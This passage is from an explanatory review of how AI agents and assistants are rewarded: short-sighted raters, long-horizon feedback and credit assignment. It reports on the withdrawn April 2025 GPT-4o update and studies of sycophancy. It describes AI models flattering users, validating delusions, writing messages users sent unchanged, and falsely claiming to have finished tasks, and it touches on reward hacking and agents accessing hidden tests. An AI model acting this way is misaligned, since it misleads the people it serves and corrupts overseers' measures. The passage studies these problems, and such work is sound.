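Reinforcement learning with these rewards raised success from 17.0 to 52.7 per cent on one standard set of routes and from 18.7 to 51.4 per cent on another. Removing either the distance reward or the discovery reward made training worse or unstable. The agent took longer routes than NaVILA, a competing system that learned by imitation from the same training routes. On the first set, NaVILA succeeded less often (46.5 per cent) but scored higher on a measure that combines success with route length (41.8, compared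 with the agent's 29.2). Huang and colleagues attribute the longer routes to additional exploration. The discovery reward doesn't distinguish between necessary and unnecessary looks.

They also tried giving each round of decisions its own credit. The agents then visited the goal more often but completed fewer tasks, partly because a decision that led to the goal could earn credit even if the agent later moved away or failed to stop there.

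### Telling a necessary detour from a setback

On video, a robot dropping a marker can look like a robot deliberately putting a duck on the floor in front of a blocked shelf. The drop adds to the remaining work because the robot has to pick the marker up again, whereas putting the duck down leaves one step fewer to go. Reward should fall only when the robot has actually regressed, not when it takes a necessary detour.

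The criterion is hard to apply. ProcVLM, one of the models in the robot benchmark, writes out the remaining actions before scoring, which is close to counting the steps left. But it recognised 54 per cent of the rises and 47 per cent of the falls.

The same question arises in mathematical reasoning when a solver notices a mistake and withdraws an earlier line. Scoring each line only for correctness gives no reason to penalize the withdrawal. A scorer that measures how close the solution looks to being finished might penalize it, because the solver has just discarded work. But if every correction earns a generous reward, a solver could gain by making mistakes in order to correct them.

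A test of whether a model can tell detours from setbacks has to include both. The dropped marker and the falling shelf test only whether a model notices a loss. A model that lowered its score whenever an object left the gripper would do well with the marker and badly with the duck. The robot benchmark also includes cases in which a model wrongly predicts a falling score, but it tests only moments when the reference score rises or falls. Putting an object aside would count as a rise only if the benchmark's list of conditions for that task included it.

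The ALFWorld tasks with a required order come closest. They include both real mistakes, such as putting the cold mug in the cabinet, and necessary steps that look unhelpful, such as taking it out again. Liu and colleagues could also compare a model's scores for the same action with and without the rest of the run. For the first step in successful runs from the 116 situations, JEV's average score rose from 0.41 to 0.59 when its input included the later steps.

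No comparable test of human raters exists in this area. The labels most like the Playhouse marks are those for ARM, a robot reward model that Liang, Lin and colleagues describe, for which people labelled movements as progressive, regressive or stagnant. A direct test could show raters the same robot putting down the same duck in two rooms, one with a box in front of the shelf and one without, and ask them to mark the action before and after seeing the rest of the video. Short-sighted raters would at first mark both actions as regressions, and their second marks would show whether hindsight had changed their minds.

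## Deployed assistants: what users rate highly and what happens later

People who use ChatGPT or Claude can give a reply a thumbs-up or thumbs-down, often before they have acted on it. Unlike the raters in most of the experiments so far, these users have real problems. OpenAI used thumbs ratings to help train a ChatGPT update that it withdrew in April 2025. Two research groups have since studied what else is associated with high ratings, one using records of real conversations and the other using experiments on personal advice.

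### The ChatGPT update of April 2025

On Thursday 24 April, OpenAI began releasing a new version of GPT-4o, a model it offered in ChatGPT, which about 500 million people were using each week. It finished the release the next day. By Sunday, the company could see that the model was not behaving as intended. It flattered people, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse. Researchers call this tendency to please or agree with users *sycophancy*. OpenAI changed the model's standing instructions that night and started restoring the previous version on Monday.

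OpenAI published two explanations. In the first, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, it wrote that it had "focused too much on short-term feedback" and had not fully considered how people's interactions with ChatGPT change over time.

The second, OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), is more detailed and attributes less of the problem to short-term feedback. OpenAI trains its models on several reward signals at once, including whether an answer is correct, whether it is safe and whether users like it. The update added a signal based on thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, and also changed the model's memory of users and the freshness of its data. Each change had looked beneficial when OpenAI tested it separately. The company's early assessment was that together they weakened its main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy. It thought the thumbs ratings had probably amplified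 the problem, because users sometimes favour agreeable replies.

An added signal can have this effect even if the main signal stays the same. Suppose the main signal scores a candid reply 0.6 points above a flattering one, while the thumbs signal scores the flattering reply 0.4 points above the candid one. The candid reply gets the higher total if the main signal has more than 40 per cent of the weight, but if it has less, training favours the flattering reply.

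This is the closest a widely used product has come to the last two steps of the 2022 argument, in which a reward model learns people's local judgements and an agent trained on it changes its behaviour. OpenAI did not explain how it turned the ratings into a reward, but presumably it trained a reward model to predict them. Neither explanation includes a comparison with an otherwise identical model trained without the thumbs data, so we can't tell how much of the sycophancy came from that data.

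### Why the tests did not stop the release

OpenAI's automated evaluations of the update, including those of the model's behaviour, generally looked good, but none of the tests it required before a release measured sycophancy. In an *A/B test*, a small number of users tried the new model and seemed to like it. Some of the expert testers who talked to the model before release said that its behaviour felt slightly off. OpenAI had not asked them to look for sycophancy, and some were more concerned about a change in tone and style. The company released the update because of the users' positive response, and later called this the wrong decision.

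The A/B test was unlikely to detect the problem. OpenAI's tests of this kind measure thumbs ratings, preferences between side-by-side replies, and patterns of use, so a model that has learned to earn thumbs-up ratings will tend to do well on them. The test therefore had the same weakness as the new reward signal, while the experts at least used a different standard.

OpenAI said it would add tests for sycophancy to its release process and treat problems such as deception or unreliability as grounds for blocking a release, even when the A/B results look good. It would also give more weight to hands-on testing and sometimes let volunteers try a model early.

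In the first explanation, OpenAI also said it planned to change how it collects and uses feedback to "heavily weight long-term user satisfaction". The feedback would then reflect a longer period, but users can stay satisfied for a long time if they never discover that the advice was bad. A study of conversations with Claude, Anthropic's AI assistant, found users who seem to have been in that position.

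### How users rate risky conversations with Claude

Sharma, McCain and colleagues (2026), in *Who's in Charge?*, analysed 1.5 million conversations from the consumer version of Claude between 12 and 19 December 2025. Two of the four authors work at Anthropic. They looked for *disempowerment*, which they define as a person ending up with less accurate beliefs, value judgements that are not really their own, or actions that conflict with their values. A transcript rarely shows whether this has happened, so they mainly measured the *potential* for it.

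To protect users' privacy, they had language models read the conversations. Claude Haiku 4.5 first removed those with no bearing on the question, such as purely technical requests. Claude Opus 4.5 then rated the rest as none, mild, moderate or severe on each of three scales:

- *Beliefs.* In severe cases, Claude confirmed a user's delusions, for example by treating ordinary technical glitches as proof of surveillance.
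- *Value judgements.* Claude called someone's partner "toxic" or told the user to leave, without asking what the user wanted from the relationship.
- *Actions.* Claude wrote complete messages to romantic interests or relatives, which users appeared to send unchanged.

More than 95 per cent of Opus's ratings were within one level of the human rating on a set of conversations that people had also labelled. The scale has only four levels, so Opus could still have confused mild cases with moderate ones.

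In its own summary of the study, Anthropic reports that severe cases were rare, at about 1 in 1,300 conversations for beliefs, 1 in 2,100 for value judgements and 1 in 6,000 for actions. The risk depended heavily on the topic. About 8 per cent of conversations about relationships and lifestyle had moderate or severe potential of at least one kind, compared with less than 1 per cent of those about software development.

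For the ratings, Sharma and colleagues used a separate sample of more than 500,000 interactions from late 2024 to late 2025, all of which users had rated with a thumbs-up or thumbs-down. They compared the share of thumbs-up in the flagged conversations with the average for the whole sample:

| Conversations | Beliefs | Value judgements | Actions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Moderate or severe potential | Above average | Above average | Above average |
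| Signs that the person was actually affected | Above average | Well below average | Well below average |

The first row supports the idea that people approve of risky replies in the moment, and the pattern was consistent across topics. It doesn't prove that users approved of the risky part, because each rating applied to a whole conversation and nobody knows how the same users would have rated a more careful reply. Users who give ratings may also differ from those who don't.

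The low ratings for value judgements and actions resemble the result of the simulated shop in *RLHS*, where customers lowered their ratings once they learned what they had bought. But the evidence here is weaker, because the shop's customers each rated the same service twice, whereas the two rows of this table contain different sets of conversations. The signs that someone had been affected also often included expressions of regret, such as "I should have listened to my intuition". A search for regretful users will find low ratings, as Sharma and colleagues recognise. Someone who sent Claude's message and was pleased with the result would not have expressed regret.

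Ratings stayed high even when users seemed to have adopted a false belief and acted on it. In the December sample, Sharma and colleagues found signs of this in 0.048 per cent of conversations, or about 720. Some of these users had ended relationships, sent confrontational messages or prepared public announcements. Most still held the belief and expressed no regret. A second rating after they had acted would probably not have helped, because they had seen consequences without recognising the mistake. Unlike the shop's customers, they had nobody to point it out.

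In the rated sample, the share of conversations with moderate or severe potential rose over the year, most sharply around June 2025, after the release of two new Claude models. But the increase was gradual, and the kinds of people who gave feedback may also have changed. Anthropic reports that sycophancy has declined from one generation of its models to the next. The trend is therefore not good evidence that training on users' approval was making Claude worse.

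### Advice that takes the user's side

Conversation records can't separate the effect of a reply from the effect of the kind of person who asked for it. *Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence* (Cheng, Lee and colleagues, 2026) addressed this by randomly assigning people to different replies.

The researchers first measured how readily 11 language models endorse what a user has done. One test used 2,000 posts from a Reddit forum where people describe a conflict and ask whether they were in the wrong. The forum had judged every poster to be in the wrong, but the models sided with the poster in 51 per cent of cases on average. One of the models was a version of GPT-4o from November 2024, months before the update that OpenAI withdrew. Restoring an earlier version therefore did not give users a model free of sycophancy.

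Cheng and colleagues then ran three experiments with a total of 2,405 people in the United States. In two of them, participants imagined they had written one of four Reddit posts. They read a reply that either defended the behaviour described in the post or agreed with the forum that it was wrong, then wrote to the other person in the conflict. In the third experiment, participants recalled a conflict from their own lives and discussed it with a chatbot for eight rounds.

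All participants rated the quality of the replies and how far they thought they were in the right. They also said how much they agreed that they should apologise, do something to improve the situation and change something about themselves. The average of those three answers measured their willingness to repair the conflict. The table gives the estimated effect of a sycophantic reply compared with a critical one, in points on seven-point scales:

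| Experiment | Participants | Quality of the reply | Belief in being right | Willingness to repair |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Imagined conflict, varying the tone | 804 | +0.64 | +2.07 | −1.34 |
| Imagined conflict, varying the stated source | 801 | +0.90 | +1.55 | −1.04 |
| Own conflict, live chat | 800 | +0.46 | +1.03 | −0.49 |

Sycophantic replies raised quality ratings by about 9 to 15 per cent and reduced participants' willingness to repair the conflict by 28, 21 and 10 per cent. Participants also trusted the sycophantic model more. In their letters to the other person, 50 per cent of those who had read sycophantic replies apologised or admitted fault, compared with 75 per cent of the others. People's judgement of the conflict did not differ significantly with the reply's tone (warm or neutral) or with whether they were told it came from a person or an AI system.

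Participants didn't seem to notice the bias. In an earlier version of the paper, Cheng, Lee and colleagues (2025) report that people called the sycophantic and critical models objective or fair about equally often. Sycophantic replies were less likely to mention the other person in the conflict or consider their point of view. When a reply leaves these out, a user who judges the advice only by its content has nothing to remind them of the omission.

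Because these experiments assigned people to groups at random, they are good evidence that the replies caused both the higher ratings and the lower willingness to repair. It is less clear how much sycophancy alone contributed, because there was no neutral group. The researchers told one version of the chatbot to treat the user's behaviour as reasonable and justified, and the other to treat it as "unreasonable, unjustified, and morally unacceptable". The harsh version may have caused part of the difference by making people feel guilty. Cheng and colleagues had tried neutral replies but found that people often read them as approval.

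It is also uncertain whether the people in the live chat ended up worse off. The researchers had asked for ambiguous conflicts, so some participants may have had nothing to apologise for. The imagined conflicts are clearer, since the forum had judged the author to be in the wrong. But all three experiments measured intentions straight after the advice, and nobody followed up to find out whether the participants apologised or the relationship recovered.

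### Whether a reward model favours the same replies

Cheng and colleagues produced sycophancy by instructing a model, so their experiments don't show whether training on users' ratings would produce it. Sharma and colleagues came closer to this question by testing a reward model of the kind Anthropic uses to train its assistants.

They had Claude Opus 4.5 write 3,600 conversations in which the user's last message invited a disempowering reply, for example by asking Claude to settle a moral question. They kept the 360 that most often led to such replies when another model had instructions to encourage them. Claude Sonnet 4.5 then wrote 32 replies to each. If the user wanted a moral verdict, giving one directly counted as disempowering, but declining to give one or asking about the user's own values did not.

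The researchers used *best-of-N sampling*, which takes N replies and keeps the one the reward model scores highest. As N grows, the chosen replies reflect the reward model's preferences more strongly. The share of disempowering replies hardly changed as N grew, though it should have risen if the reward model had learned to favour them.

This result weakens the inference from users' ratings to what an assistant learns in training. Users gave more thumbs-up to risky conversations, but this reward model did not strongly favour risky replies. Its developers had trained it to prefer helpful, honest and harmless replies, so it may differ a great deal from one trained on thumbs ratings alone. It didn't discourage disempowering replies either, so a developer could not rely on it to correct the problem.

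The test has weaknesses. The model that labelled the replies sometimes labelled the same advice differently because one version added a phrase such as "but you know best". Choosing among 32 replies is also a milder test than reinforcement learning, which can lead a model to write replies it would rarely have written before training. A more direct experiment would train two copies of an assistant that differ only in whether thumbs ratings contribute to the reward, then compare what happened to people who followed each copy's advice.

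### Flattery and necessary detours

Even that experiment would not fully test the concern that DeepMind's team raised in 2022, which was about raters rejecting useful steps rather than approving harmful replies. An assistant can have one problem without the other. For example, a programming assistant that never flatters anyone might still refuse to remove a faulty part of a program because the program would stop running until the replacement was ready.

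The raters' motives differ too. Someone who watches a robot put a duck on the floor has no personal reason to dislike the step. Someone who asks whether they treated a friend badly has a stake in the answer, and may prefer a flattering reply even if they know all the facts. Showing raters more of the situation could therefore correct their judgement of the robot's step without changing their judgement of the flattering reply.

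The two problems overlap when good advice is unwelcome at first, as with the honest replies in the shop. Apologising, for example, is unpleasant but may save a friendship. Participants in the experiments by Cheng and colleagues gave lower ratings to the replies that made them more willing to apologise. But those replies also told them they had behaved badly, so the low ratings may have been a reaction to the criticism.

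Asking users about their own values before giving a verdict delays the answer without criticising anyone, so it is closer to the clarifying questions that *CollabLLM* rewarded. Anthropic's reward model did not consistently give such replies lower scores in the best-of-N test. This is modest evidence against the 2022 concern, but only for one reward model and one kind of delay. The invented conversations also ended with the reply, so nobody could check whether the question led to a better decision.

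## How scarce long-horizon feedback is and what can replace it

It can take months to find out whether an apology repaired a friendship. To train an assistant for results like that, designers would have to wait and then judge the whole episode. DeepMind's team named this remedy for short-sighted raters in 2022. But judging longer stretches of behaviour produces fewer judgements and makes it harder to work out which steps led to each one. Designers can instead predict the long-run result or replace it with something they can check sooner.

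### Labels per hour of behaviour

In *Improving Multimodal Interactive Agents with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, raters left about 14 marks on each five-minute episode, or 168 per hour of behaviour. One verdict per episode would have given 12 per hour. To extend this to longer tasks, assume that a working day lasts 8 hours, that a month has 20 working days, and that one rater gives one verdict when each task ends. The last column applies these rates to the roughly 30,400 hours of behaviour in the study:

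| What gets a label | Labels per hour | Labels from 30,400 hours |
|---|---|---|
| Moments within an episode | 168 | 5.1 million |
| A five-minute task | 12 | 365,000 |
| A one-day task | 0.125 | 3,800 |
| A one-month task | 0.006 | 190 |

InstructGPT's reward model used about 33,000 prompts. Collecting as many judgements on month-long tasks would take 5.3 million hours of behaviour, or 2,750 agents working for a year. The agents could work in parallel, but the first judgement would still take a month to arrive. DeepMind's team pointed out that a reward model gives useful judgements only for behaviour close to that of the current agent, so people have to label new behaviour as the agent changes. With month-long tasks, each round of labelling would take at least a month.

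The table counts hours of agent behaviour, which can differ greatly from the hours raters spend judging it. A rater might judge a 160-hour task by looking at the result for ten minutes, since nobody would watch 160 hours of video. That takes little time, but the judgement leaves out how the agent reached the result.

Long tasks are also hard to measure for other purposes. METR, a research organisation that estimates how long a task AI systems can complete, reported in *Time Horizon 1.1* (January 2026) that only 5 of its 31 tasks of eight hours or more had measured human completion times. These times are scarce for a similar reason to long-horizon reward labels, since someone has to work through the whole task to produce each one.

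### One verdict for many steps

If a robot takes 100 steps and fails, the failure alone doesn't show which step went wrong. Working out how much each step contributed to a result is called *credit assignment*, and it gets harder as runs get longer.

Fu, Frans and colleagues (2026), in *Long-Horizon Language Model Reinforcement Learning via Progressive Point Matching*, calculated how quickly the useful signal fades. They considered a task with n intermediate results, such as the lemmas in a proof. Once the prerequisites for a result are in place, the agent reaches it with probability p, independently of the others. It earns a reward only if it reaches them all. Each run suggests a change to the agent's policy. The signal is the average of these changes, and the noise is how much they vary from run to run. Fu and colleagues proved that the ratio of signal to noise is proportional to

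$$p^{n/2}$$

In a simplified version, the agent succeeds in a share q = pⁿ of its runs. A reward of 1 that arrives with probability q has a mean of q and, when q is small, a standard deviation of about √q. The ratio of mean to standard deviation is therefore about √q, or p^(n/2).

With p = 0.9, this factor is 0.35 for 20 steps and 0.005 for 100. Averaging over N runs multiplies the ratio by √N, so matching the 20-step ratio at 100 steps takes about 4,600 times as many runs. But the factor for 100 steps rises to 0.61 at p = 0.99. An agent that notices its mistakes and tries again has a higher p, and training also raises p, so the problem is worst at the start of training on hard tasks.

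### Paying for partial results

Fu and colleagues' remedy, *progressive point matching*, rewards the agent for reaching intermediate results. A language model extracts the main intermediate results from one worked solution to each problem, and another estimates how many of them the agent has reached at several points in its attempt. The reward for each segment between those points is the increase in that number.

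An agent that reached the answer by a different route would miss some of these results and lose reward, so the method gives full credit for all of them as soon as the agent reaches the goal. Fu and colleagues proved that, if some policy can reach the goal with certainty, the best policies are then the same as under a reward for the final answer alone. In their model of the task, the signal-to-noise ratio now stays constant when each result depends on the one before, and grows with √n when the results are independent.

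They tested this on GSM-Infinite, a set of computer-generated mathematics problems whose length can be varied. All the agents started from the same small language model, Qwen3-1.7B. The figures are success rates in per cent, for problems with a shortest path of 8, 16 or 24 steps from the given facts to the answer:

| Reward | 8 steps | 16 steps | 24 steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (untrained model) | 13.4 | 5.6 | 5.6 |
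| Final answer only | 68.4 | 8.4 | 9.1 |
| Correctness of each segment | 32.9 | 7.5 | 8.0 |
| Intermediate results, one score per run | 75.8 | 33.4 | 8.9 |
| Intermediate results, one score per segment | 65.2 | 41.5 | 19.1 |

On the shortest problems, rewarding the final answer worked about as well as scoring each segment for the results it reached, but on longer problems it barely improved on the untrained model. Reasoning can be correct without bringing the answer any closer, and agents rewarded for correct reasoning in each segment did even worse, although they were also rewarded for the final answer.

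In another experiment, Fu and colleagues chose problems that the starting model had failed in all 16 attempts. About 95 per cent of the attempts during training produced a usable signal with progressive point matching, compared with about 0.2 per cent when only the final answer counted. But the gains on ordinary competition problems were small or absent. On the 2025 AIME, an American mathematics competition, the model scored 53.5 per cent when trained with progressive point matching and 56.0 per cent when trained with final-answer rewards.

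The method also depends on checking the final answer. When Fu and colleagues removed that part of the reward, success on the 24-step problems fell from 19.1 to 6.3 per cent. A person or model must also have already solved each training problem, which is a serious restriction for work that takes a month.

The score for partial progress in this scheme can never fall. That works for proofs, where an extra lemma does no harm, and for many necessary detours. If the worked solution for the duck includes moving the box, the robot earns a point for moving it and loses nothing by putting the duck down. But if the robot breaks the duck, its progress score stays the same, and only the check on the final result can detect the damage.

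### How much more data whole-run verdicts need

*Do We Need to Verify Step by Step?* (Jia, Rakhlin and Xie, 2025) reaches a more optimistic conclusion about learning from a fixed set of N recorded runs, each H steps long, when only each run's total reward is known. The learner fits a reward model for single steps so that its predictions for each run add up to the recorded total.

Let J(π) be the true expected total reward of a policy π, and let Ĵ(π) be the expected total according to the fitted model. Jia and colleagues proved that, with probability at least 1 − δ,

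$$|\hat{J}(\pi) - J(\pi)| \lesssim H^{3/2}\sqrt{\frac{C \log(|\mathcal{R}|/\delta)}{N}}$$

where |R| is the number of candidate reward models and the symbol ≲ leaves out a constant. The theorem has several assumptions:

- The total is a sum of step rewards, each of which depends only on the current state and action. Totals lie between 0 and 1.
- The true reward is among the candidates.
- The runs are independent and come from the same policy.
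- The recordings cover what the new policy will do. C is the largest factor by which the new policy reaches any state and takes any action there more often than the recorded one did.

If C stays the same, N has to grow in proportion to H³ to keep the error constant. Runs that are five times as long would therefore need up to 125 times as many recordings. This is still a large increase, but far smaller than the 4,600-fold increase in the earlier calculation.

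A model that learns step rewards from totals can make errors that cancel in some runs but show up in others. It might score moving the box 0.3 too low and placing the duck 0.3 too high, and still predict the right total for every run that includes both. But in runs where no box is in the way, it would overestimate the total by 0.3. Jia and colleagues show more generally that when many runs pass through the same state, the errors before and after it can't vary much without making some totals wrong. Learning from totals has an advantage for detours, because nobody scores the moment when the robot moves the box, so nobody can misjudge it.

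However, the theorem depends heavily on the coverage condition. If no robot in the recordings ever moved a box, C is infinite for a policy that does, and the theorem guarantees nothing. C can also grow quickly with the length of the task. Suppose the recorded robot completes each of 100 steps with probability 0.9 and any failure ends the run. It finishes about once in 37,600 runs, so C is about 37,600 for a policy that always finishes. The exponential factor that Fu and colleagues found then appears in C.

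The condition is especially weak for language models. When a model writes word by word, its state includes everything it has written, so texts that differ in an early word never reach the same state again. Jia and colleagues note that C then amounts to a ratio between the probabilities of whole runs, which can grow exponentially with length. Their bound is more useful in robotics, where different histories can lead to the same arrangement of objects.

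In *When Does Trajectory-Level Supervision Permit Efficient Offline Reinforcement Learning?*, Ren and Xie (2026) determined how many runs are needed when a run's total reward is the sum of its rewards at each step. With adequate coverage, the number needed for a given error, measured as a share of the highest possible total, grows with the square of the run length (H²), so runs five times as long require 25 times as many. Ren and Xie also proved that no algorithm can do better in general, apart from logarithmic factors.

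But they found that when a task counts as a success only if every step succeeds, a learner may in the worst case need on the order of 2^H runs, even when actions have predictable outcomes and the recordings cover the right behaviour. The difficulty arises when nobody can see which steps have succeeded. In a month of bookkeeping, for example, one wrong entry may make the final balance wrong without leaving any other trace. The duck is an easier case, because the final scene shows whether the job is done.

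*Outcome-Based Online Reinforcement Learning* (2025) found a similar division for agents that collect their own data. Under a coverage condition, learning from verdicts on whole runs takes only about H times as much data as learning from rewards for each step, but in some problems it takes exponentially more.

How much long-horizon feedback is needed depends partly on how raters express their verdicts. A rater who reports that a robot completed four of its five chores provides more information than one who reports only that it didn't finish, and neither has to judge individual steps.

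### Outcomes that a program can check

A program can replace human raters wherever it can test the result. Each check then costs almost nothing, but the agent still has to finish its run first.

*Long-Horizon-Terminal-Bench 2.0* (Li, Li and colleagues, 2026) measured what happens during that wait. The benchmark has 77 tasks, such as repairing a climate-analysis program or reproducing a published experiment, which an agent carries out by typing commands into a computer. Each run can last up to three hours, and an automatic grader scores the work from 0 to 1 every 30 minutes. A score of at least 0.95 counts as a solution. Li and colleagues tested 15 models in 1,145 runs.

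The early scores were often too low. Of 693 runs compared at the 30-minute mark, 267 (39 per cent) later gained more than 0.05, and 60 reached 0.95. Even after an hour, 181 runs gained more than 0.05 and 38 became solutions. The opposite error was less common, with 65 runs ending more than 0.05 below their score at 30 or 60 minutes. Most of these were in games and puzzles, where a later move can ruin earlier work.

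Stopping every run after an hour would have excluded 42 per cent of the solutions. The strongest model, GPT-6 Astra, would have lost only two of its 36 solutions, but Tencent's Hunyuan hy4 would have ranked ninth instead of fourth. Not all late successes involve long-term plans, though. Hunyuan hy4 took 141 seconds per step, so part of its delay was slow computing. An early score also can't distinguish an agent that has spent half an hour on useful preparation from one that has achieved nothing.

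Across all models, 92 per cent of agents' claims to have finished came from runs that never passed, so their own reports could not replace a check. Partial credit was more useful. On 30 tasks in which agents had to recreate the behaviour of a hidden program, the average score was 0.22 with pass-or-fail grading and 0.65 when the grader gave credit for intermediate stages.

Waiting for long-term outcomes is expensive even without human raters. At public list prices, one attempt at one task cost $48 on average and $397 with GPT-6 Astra. The default training settings used by Fu and colleagues imply 19,200 runs, which would cost about $930,000 at the average price. The third hour accounted for 51 per cent of spending but only 21 per cent of solutions. These estimates ignore discounts for processing the same text again, so they exaggerate the cost of late solutions. A developer would also pay less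 to run its own model.

Graders can also be wrong. Li and colleagues had to fix faults that stopped some tasks from producing a score, and they checked successful runs for signs that an agent had accessed the hidden tests. Even a correct grader may measure too little, as happened with the Playhouse agent trained on programmed scores.

### Rubrics for steps

A *rubric* is a list of criteria for good work. A language model can apply one to each step an agent takes, so that feedback arrives long before the final test. *SWE-TRACE* (Han, Xie and colleagues, 2026) uses this approach for agents that repair software. These agents may take tens or hundreds of steps before the tests run, so a second model, the "Rubric-Agent", scores the intermediate steps during reinforcement learning.

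Before that stage, the agent learns from demonstrations, which Han and colleagues select with a separate step score. At each point, a model proposes several actions, and the program keeps the one with the highest

$$S = \lambda_1\Delta_{\text{test}} + \lambda_2\Delta_{\text{scope}} + \lambda_3\Delta_{\text{patch}} + \lambda_4\Delta_{\text{info}} - \lambda_5 C_{\text{tokens}} - \lambda_6 C_{\text{redundant}}$$

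An action gains points if it improves the test results, moves closer to the faulty part of the program, resembles the correct repair or reveals useful information. It loses points for length and repetition. The λs are weights.

This score rewards some useful detours, such as reading an error message, which repairs nothing but earns points for information. It can undervalue others. Suppose the proper repair changes a function that ten other parts of the program use, so ten tests fail until the agent updates all ten parts. A superficial fix that makes one more test pass would score higher on the first term. The third term can correct this because Han and colleagues planted the bugs and know the right repair, but a developer facing a real bug has no known repair to compare with.

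The program also saves the rejected actions as negative examples, which help train the later reward model. If the program rejects a necessary detour, the reward model may learn to give that step a low score. This would be the same process DeepMind's team described, with a formula in place of a short-sighted rater.

After selecting a successful run, Han and colleagues shorten it by deleting actions that the final program doesn't depend on. In effect, this tests whether each step was necessary, so a repair that temporarily broke something would be kept if the final program needs it. The test is less suitable for steps that gather information. An agent may need to read an error message to choose its repair, but the finished program would still work if that step were deleted. The deletions mainly target repeated inspections and edits that the agent later overwrote, which reduces the risk of removing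 a step the agent needed.

Han and colleagues report that the full system substantially improved two models, with 4 and 30 billion parameters, on a standard set of software repairs. But more frequent feedback is not always better. On GSM-Infinite, scoring each segment for correctness halved the success rate on the shortest problems.

### Estimates of later success

Step scores can also come from the results of earlier runs. *AutoPSV* (2024) trains a model on whether complete solutions to a problem were right, then applies it to unfinished ones. It proves that an ideally trained model's score estimates the chance of reaching a correct answer. If that estimate drops sharply after a step, the method labels the step as an error. A step that looks odd but usually leads to a correct answer would still score high.

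*Learning Process Rewards via Success Visitation Matching for Efficient RL* (2026) describes a related reward for states. The agent gains reward in states that led to success in earlier runs and loses it in states that led to failure. This is added to the original reward for success and is meant to leave the best policies unchanged. But if most early runs in which the robot put the duck on the floor ended in failure, the agent would lose reward for entering that state until enough runs that passed through it had succeeded.

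Jia and colleagues proved a result that limits the harm from learning from poor runs. Take any policy μ, however bad, and use its advantages as step rewards. The expected sum of these rewards under another policy π is

$$\mathbb{E}_\pi\Big[\sum_t A^\mu(s_t, a_t)\Big] = J(\pi) - J(\mu)$$

Since J(μ) is fixed, the policy that maximises this sum also maximises the true total. For example, if μ is a robot that always stands still, putting the duck down has an advantage of −1, because the robot loses a point and then never gets the ten points for the shelf. Pushing the box and picking the duck up again each have an advantage of 0, and placing the duck on the shelf has an advantage of +10. The advantages for the whole job add up to +9, so an agent that sums these rewards without discounting still does the job.

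An agent that looks only one step ahead would refuse to put the duck down. Errors in the estimated advantages can also add up over a run, and the upper bound on the resulting loss grows in proportion to H, the length of the run. Jia and colleagues found that using the value of an action as the reward, without subtracting the value of the state, can lead to a bad policy even when the estimates are exact. This fits the earlier example of the agent that stayed at a halfway point to keep collecting the same credit.

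### Short-term measures tested against long-term results

Economists face the same delay when they evaluate a job-training programme by its effect on people's later careers. Athey, Chetty, Imbens and Kang (2019), in *The Surrogate Index*, combine several short-term measures into a prediction of the long-term result. They fit the prediction to older records that contain both, then apply it to a new experiment that has only the short-term measures:

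$$\text{index} = \mathbb{E}[\text{long-term result} \mid \text{short-term measures}]$$

The estimated long-term effect is the difference in the average index between people who received the treatment and people who didn't. It is correct under three conditions:

- The assignment to treatment is random, or as good as random once the analysis accounts for people's known characteristics.
- The treatment affects the long-term result only through the short-term measures in the index.
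- The short-term measures predict the long-term result in the same way in the older records and in the new experiment.

Athey and colleagues tested the method on a job-training experiment in California. After only a year and a half, researchers could have estimated the programme's effect on average employment over nine years, using early employment rates as the short-term measures. The standard errors would have been 35 per cent smaller.

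For an AI assistant, the long-term result might be whether users still think a month later that its advice was good. The short-term measures could include ratings, follow-up questions and whether people acted on the advice. An index of these short-term measures could credit a useful step that raters dislike, because the records determine how much each measure counts. If the records showed that people who had to answer a clarifying question were less satisfied at first but better off a month later, the index could count the question in the assistant's favour.

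The conditions are hardest to meet when an agent trains on the index. Suppose that half of the conversations in the older records were highly rated, and that 80 per cent of those turned out well, compared with 40 per cent of the rest. Overall, 60 per cent turned out well. A new assistant then earns high ratings in 90 per cent of its conversations, so the index predicts that 76 per cent will turn out well. If the assistant only flatters people more and gives the same advice as before, the true figure is still 60 per cent.

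In the *RLHS* study with people, when the assistant had been trained on immediate feedback, immediate ratings also failed to predict how good purchases were. A designer would therefore have to collect new long-term results after each substantial round of training to check whether the short-term measures still predict them.

### Which tasks training favours

When feedback is slow, developers have a strong incentive to train on tasks they can check quickly. Han and colleagues started with more than 1,000 software projects and kept 77, because a project had to run in a standard container and come with working tests. They then planted bugs only in functions the tests covered, which raised the share of usable examples from 35 to 51 per cent. Li and colleagues limited their runs to three hours because of the cost.

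These choices are sensible, but they leave out a good deal of valuable work. A programmer may spend a day reorganising code so that next year's changes will be easier. Today's tests give the same result before and after, so an agent trained on them gets no reward for the extra day's work, and a penalty on length would lower its reward.

Skills learned on short tasks may carry over to longer ones. Fu and colleagues trained agents with limits of about 4,000 or 8,000 tokens (words or parts of words) and tested them with 16,000. On the hardest problems, agents trained at the lower limit did at least as well as those trained at the higher one. At 8,000 tokens, agents had learned to guess an answer early, while at 4,000 they could earn reward only from intermediate results. But the test limit was at most four times the training limit, and a working month is about 50 times as long as a three-hour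 run. Some designers also have a reason not to train directly on distant results. MONA, for example, restricts long-run optimisation to prevent multi-step reward hacks.

For the longest tasks, most of the training signal will therefore have to come from predictions made by a rater, a value estimate, a simulation or a surrogate index. The few long-run verdicts that designers can collect may be more useful for testing those predictions than for training an agent. The 190 month-long verdicts in the table are far too few to fit a reward model of the usual kind. But if they came from a random sample of tasks, designers could use them to estimate how often a short-term prediction is right, with a margin of error of about 7 percentage points. Designers would need a separate sample of tasks with necessary detours, because a prediction that is usually right could still be wrong about most of those.
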